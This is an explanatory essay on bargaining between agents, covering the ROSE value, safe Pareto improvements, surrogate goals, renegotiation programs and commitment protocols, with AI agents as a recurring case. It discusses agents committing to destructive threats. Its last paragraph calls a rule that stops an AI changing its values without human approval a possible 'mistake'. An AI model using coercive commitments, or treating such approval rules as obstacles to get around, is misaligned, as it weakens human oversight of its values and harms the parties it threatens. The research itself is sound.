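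Suppose B chooses between two projects and A can only make payments. The first project gives A $10 and B $41, and the second gives A $40 and B $30. Together they get $51 from the first project and $70 from the second. B will not accept less than $41, so A pays B $11 to choose the second. A ends up with $29 and B with $41, whichever agent has the initiative.

Suppose B also has a button that destroys $100 of A's money without benefiting B. An older solution, the cooperative-competitive value, starts from the outcome if each side tried to do as well as possible relative to the other, then divides the gains from cooperation equally. Without the button, it gives A $19.50 and B $50.50. With the button, it gives A −$30.50 and B $100.50. The ROSE value stays at $29 for A and $41 for B, because it is based on B doing whatever earns B the most, and pressing the button earns B nothing.

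In the division of $10, the agent with the initiative takes practically everything, so each gets $5 on average. Either agent can still threaten the other, because the ROSE value fully resists only threats such as the button, which does the same damage whatever A does. A commitment to $9 is a conditional threat, since it destroys B's money only if B refuses to give way. An agent can profit from inventing new conditional threats, but its profit depends on what it gains when the other gives way, not on how much damage it could do.

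Resistance to the button is also one of the assumptions behind the ROSE value, along with conditions such as giving each agent at least what it can secure on its own. The proposal doesn't show that an agent reasoning from more basic principles would accept these assumptions, and some games have several ROSE solutions.

If the agents cannot transfer utility to each other at a fixed rate, the ROSE value uses an imaginary exchange rate between their utilities. When A's utility is proportional to the money it receives and B's is the square root of the money it receives, the ROSE value gives A $5.56 and B $4.44. The Nash solution gives A $6.67, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it $6.18. If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the ROSE value, their demands total $11.11, which is more than the $10 available.

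## Can the two sides limit the damage without agreeing on the split?

Two agents with different standards of fairness may both want a failed negotiation to do less damage. They could keep their demands and agree only on what happens if those demands are incompatible.

If A expects B to give way, A expects $9 from bargaining and has no reason to agree in advance to take $5 each. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives an example in which someone can have Alice and Bob either play Chicken or take $5 each, and the better choice depends on how they would have played Chicken. A and B can't settle whether to take $5 each by comparing what they expect from bargaining, because each gains by claiming to expect its own favourite outcome, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*.

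### Delegates and the desert

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves no party worse off, however the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), define it for people who leave their decisions to delegates. Write Π(G) for the outcome when the delegates play game G, and u for what that outcome is worth to each person they represent. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

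u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every party, with certainty.

In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each can demand the desert or leave it to the other, and each can send an army or only its leader. A country with an army can invade one without, so sending an army is always better. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war if they sent armies, but not if they sent only their leaders. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own.

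The parliaments can tell their commissions to send no army, but to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one, since otherwise a country could gain by sending its army. The commissions now face the same choice as before, with the options renamed. If Aliceland would have demanded the desert and Bobbesia would have yielded, they still do so, but without armies. If both would have gone to war, both leaders demand the desert and nobody fights.

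This assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if their actions match one to one and each player's payoffs differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. When the actions can be matched in several ways, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes only that the outcomes correspond under one of them.

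Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's plan, the commissions make the demands they would have made anyway, so neither country has to forecast who would have won a war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) mentions another way to avoid a war, a lottery that gives each side the territory with the probability that it would have won, but the two sides would have to agree on that probability.

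A and B could do the same with their $10. Each sends a delegate. If both delegates demand $9, A and B take $5 each but pay the delegates as if A and B had received nothing. The delegates clash as often as before, but no money is wasted.

The plan changes if A bargains for itself, because A knows that a clash brings $5. Holding out earns A $5 instead of $1 if B also holds out, and $9 instead of $5 if B gives way. So A always holds out. B does too, and each gets $5, the even split that an agent expecting $9 would have refused.

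An agent might limit the damage by giving its successor a surrogate goal, which DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes as a way to draw threats away from what the agent really values. Suppose B fears that someone will threaten to burn down its house. B builds a successor that minds the destruction of a certain pebble as much as the loss of the house, and is equally likely to pay to prevent either. If destroying the pebble costs the threatener slightly less, the threatener will threaten the pebble instead. The successor gives in as often as B would have, but when it refuses, the threatener destroys the pebble and B keeps its house.

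### Bargaining with tokens

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study players who bargain for themselves. The players first commit to real actions and payments for each combination of tokens, which are moves that mean nothing on their own. They then choose their tokens.

One of their examples is a game of Chicken in which a crash costs each player 9. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this, but together the players can use the 8 to set up a gentler game, in which every payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. A crash now costs each player 2 instead of 9, a payoff of 1 becomes 3, and the top payoff stays at 5. The players' incentives are unchanged, so they should play the same way, and neither can end up worse off.

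The division of $10 has no spare value of this kind. A gets $9 in one efficient outcome and $1 in another. Efficient means that neither side could get more without the other getting less, so a new game that leaves neither side worse off must keep these payoffs the same. If it turns each of A's payoffs v into mv + b, then 9m + b = 9 and m + b = 1. The only solution is m = 1 and b = 0, so the $0 that A gets from a collision stays at $0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in any two-player game whose plausible outcomes include two different efficient divisions, no isomorphic token game is an improvement, even if the players can commit to destroying money. Payments between A and B wouldn't help either, since the efficient outcomes already use the whole $10.

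A and B can recover the expected loss from a clash by selling an outsider the right to the money. Suppose they always collect the $10 and divide it as their tokens indicate, but promise all of it to the outsider if their tokens clash. If each holds out 80% of the time, they clash 64% of the time, so the promise is worth $6.40. The outsider pays this in advance, and A and B take $3.20 each. Each gets this $3.20 regardless of the tokens, so it doesn't affect their incentives, and each now expects $5 instead of $1.80. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that arrangements with outsiders are possible in essentially every game whose total payoff can vary. But the outsider has to trust that A and B have not secretly agreed on a split, and A and B still have to agree on how to share the $6.40.

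### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for safe Pareto improvements in program games, where each side's program can read the other's. Each player submits the program that looks best given its own beliefs about the other. These beliefs may be wrong, and the players need not end up in equilibrium, so A and B can both submit programs that demand $9.

A renegotiation program consists of a default program, which makes the player's usual demand, and a rule that names a replacement for each wasteful outcome. It runs as follows:

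1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, run the default program against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both rules name the same replacement for that outcome, carry out the replacement.
4. Otherwise, carry out the default outcome.

In DiGiovanni's example, two agents must decide whose values to build into a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, the agents make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both programs replace the doomsday device with an ordinary struggle for control.

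Since the replacements must match exactly, choosing one can become another bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both players. Suppose A and B each demand $9 of the $10. A would accept any outcome that gives A at most $9 and B at most $1, and B would accept the reverse. The sets overlap only where neither gets more than $1, so each gets $1 and they throw away the remaining $8.

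The players do not also have to bargain over the shared rule, because they can adjust their sets to reach the same outcome under any rule. But each program must be able to vary its set according to the other program. Suppose B would accept only two outcomes: $1 each, or $8 for A and 50 cents for B. If A always included $1 each in its set, the rule might pick that outcome, and A would get $1 instead of $8.

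### What the programs guarantee

Under certain assumptions, players who choose programs this way each get at least the smallest payoff they could receive in any efficient outcome. If E is the set of efficient outcomes, player i's guarantee is

the minimum of uᵢ(a) over all outcomes a in E.

If a program would leave someone below this minimum, A can add outcomes to its set that give A at least its own minimum and give B only B's minimum, or what B was already getting if that is more. Nothing changes if B accepts none of these outcomes, and A does at least as well as before if B accepts one. Each player therefore has a reason to add such outcomes, and if both do, their sets overlap at an outcome that gives each player its minimum.

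A should not be more generous than this, because also offering outcomes that are better for B would give B a reason to reject A's favourite outcome and wait for one of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may have no incentive to go beyond the minimum, so no higher guarantee holds in general.

The result requires the players to know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently and be able to read each other's programs exactly. It also requires a player to prefer the larger of two sets with equal expected payoffs. Adding outcomes that both players like at least as well must not cause the shared rule to pick something worse for either of them.

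The most debatable assumption is that A is certain B will not punish it for renegotiating or for adding these outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this is plausible because the additions give B no new reason to make things worse for A.

In the $10 game, the guarantee may be worth nothing. If A can demand the whole $10, a 10/0 split is efficient, so B's smallest efficient share is zero, the same as B gets in a collision. If each agent has to leave the other at least $1, the guarantee rises to $1.

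It is worth much more if a collision leaves each side $20 poorer, perhaps because they fight over the money.

| Version of the game | Each gets from a collision | Each gets at least, with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Any demand up to $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Demands of at most $9 | $0 | $1 |
| Any demand up to $10, collisions costly | −$20 | $0 |

In the costly version, the two agents together lose $40 in a collision and miss out on the $10 they could have shared, so they end up $50 worse off than if they had agreed. With renegotiation, they end up at most $10 worse off. The programs can prevent the $40 loss, but they do not recover the $10.

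### Time to withdraw

Another approach is to let agents take back commitments that turn out to clash. For example, a demand could lapse if the other side has made an incompatible one. But if B knows that A's demand will lapse, B can demand more. If both agents see this, both may prefer a demand that never lapses.

A protocol called Boomerang tries to prevent this by controlling when commitments become final. It needs a trusted system, such as a blockchain or an international body, to register each commitment and its arrival time. Every commitment stays provisional for the same fixed time, say one minute. Before the minute is up, its maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and reveals the decision afterwards. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own deadline is later.

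Suppose A registers a demand for $9 one second into the game, and B does the same a second later. B's deadline comes after A's, so B can submit the decision "withdraw if A does not". A keeps its demand and B withdraws, leaving A with $9 and B with $1. The order of registration therefore determines who gives way. If each is equally likely to register first, each expects $5. More generally, if A is first with probability w, B expects 9 − 8w dollars. This is more than the $1.80 B would expect in the mixed equilibrium as long as A is first less than 90% of the time.

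The protocol's designer wanted the only race to be at the beginning, and added rules to prevent another at the deadline. Nobody can make a commitment final early. Anyone who learns the contents of a sealed decision before the deadline can cancel the commitment, so A would be unwise to show B that it intends to keep its demand. Agents must also wait to submit their decisions, since a quick decision might suggest that the agent does not plan to withdraw.

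These rules may work for agents that cannot predict each other, but A and B can predict even a sealed demand. B might adopt a policy of keeping its demand even when it registers second. If A foresees this, it earns $1 by withdrawing and nothing by keeping its own demand. A has the same reason to be known for never withdrawing, so they are back in the stalemate even though they have a minute to reconsider.

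A further rule moves some of the race back to the deadline, even for ordinary agents. Under this rule, B can offer A a better deal in return for withdrawing, and A can reject the offer in the hope of another. A can keep doing this until there is no time for a new offer. The designer suggests a cut-off for offers, but A can use the same tactic just before it.

The protocol also has to stop agents from making commitments elsewhere. For example, B could pay a reliable intermediary to seal and submit a decision without revealing the exact submission to anyone. B could then publicly announce the decision. The designer thinks the hardest part is persuading the people who run the registration system to adopt the rules.

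### The case for a technical solution

In April 2025, the essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) need not hurry to commit. An agent only has to commit before it examines the other's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other to follow. Until then, it can think as carefully as it likes, as long as it doesn't simulate the other agent.

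The essay also proposes a way to keep the losses from small disagreements small. Each agent commits to a demand without looking at the other's. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, each agent destroys whatever the other gets beyond the share it meant to leave. It then destroys another 50 cents for every dollar it falls short of its own demand.

Suppose both demand $5.10 of the $10. Each means to leave the other $4.90, so both fall short, and each shortfall triggers more destruction. The process settles when each agent's final share x satisfies

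x = 4.90 − (5.10 − x)/2,

which gives $4.70. Their demands overlapped by only 20 cents, and they lose 60 cents between them.

The additional penalty discourages A from demanding a lot in the hope of meeting a pushover. Without it, A could demand $7 and still get $4.90 from a B that demanded $5.10, which is the most A could get from that B. If B asked for only $3, A would get the full $7. With the penalty, demanding $7 from the B that demanded $5.10 leaves A with $2.80 and B with 90 cents.

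The method preserves less of the surplus when both agents demand much more than half. If both demand d dollars, with d at least 5, each ends up with 20 − 3d dollars. At $6 each gets $2, and at about $6.67 nothing is left. Two agents that demand $9 would destroy everything, as they do without the method. The essay predicts that superintelligent agents will anticipate each other's biases well enough to choose nearly compatible demands, but this assumes much of the agreement that A and B lack.

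Readers disagreed about agents that turn themselves into "rocks", which make an ultimatum and can no longer respond to anything. The essay's author argued that a powerful agent cannot do this convincingly before other agents have made their own commitments, because those agents can refuse to look at what it has done. Another participant thought looking did no harm, because an agent known to refuse a rock's unfair offer still discourages others from becoming rocks.

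The author soon became less confident. On 13 April, they noted that an agent might imagine its opponent accurately by accident before committing, but still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. Three days later, they reported a potentially fatal flaw. A sensible agent might make an exception for any rock that formed without knowing about the exception. Yielding to such rocks saves something from each encounter and doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become one. But then an agent benefits from becoming a rock, as long as it doesn't know about the benefit. The author still thought the graded penalties could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

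### When a softer landing raises the demand

Every arrangement that makes collisions cheaper also makes it less risky to hold out. Suppose A and B again choose between holding out for $9 and best-responding. Let f be what each gets after a collision. If B holds out with probability h, A expects fh + 9(1 − h) dollars from holding out and 5 − 4h from best-responding. These are equal when

h = 4/(5 − f),

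for any f up to $1. Above that, both always hold out.

| Each gets after a collision | Chance that each holds out | Each expects |
|---|---|---|
| −$20 | 16% | $4.36 |
| $0 | 80% | $1.80 |
| $0.50 | 89% | $1.44 |
| $1 | 100% | $1.00 |
| $3 | 100% | $3.00 |

The fear of losing $20 keeps both agents cautious, so they hold out only 16% of the time. If renegotiation replaced that loss with $0 and they held out no more often, each would expect $4.87. But if they respond to the lower risk by holding out more often, each expects $1.80, which is $2.56 less than without renegotiation. This assumes that each agent knows how often the other holds out. If each is instead sure that the other will give way, both hold out even at the risk of losing $20, and renegotiation then saves them $20 each.

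The guarantee in program games does not rule out this loss, because it assumes that A's beliefs about B stay the same whichever program A chooses. Here, B becomes more aggressive because the fallback exists.

DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, treats this as an open problem. A may worry that B will accept the fallback and demand more because of it, or that B will reject the fallback but still demand more from an agent known to offer one. A and B may also insist on different fallbacks.

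A could protect itself by accepting a fallback only if B would have made the same demand had A not taken part. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence. Agents that submit programs independently and keep their original demands satisfy it automatically, because B cannot adjust its choice to A's participation.

A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires B to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that A would not take part. In the costly version of the game, B might hold out 80% of the time against everyone because it expects most of them to accept a fallback. This satisfies participation independence, since B behaves the same whether or not A takes part. But it fails the stricter condition, because B would have held out only 16% of the time if it had known that no fallback was available. It is unclear whether agents need to meet the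 stricter condition, or how they could prove that they do.

The agenda also reports a flaw that Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the 2024 programs. The programs offer the minimum payoff to any opponent that uses the same type of program, even one that has become more aggressive in renegotiation. Such an opponent has little to lose by rejecting everything except its favourite outcomes. DiGiovanni thinks the programs can make the offer conditional on the opponent not doing this, but has not yet confirmed that the mathematics works.

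It is also uncertain whether the argument holds when one agent commits first. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests it does, but wants to check this more carefully. An opponent that refuses to renegotiate may avoid studying A's program in detail, for fear of exploitation, and demand more from anyone who renegotiates at all. A could not deter this by attaching precise conditions to its offer, because the opponent would not read them.

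DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks a mistake could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then left no humans to ask, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test, among other things, how well current models reason about safe Pareto improvements. So far it reports only an informal impression that they mostly do so poorly.
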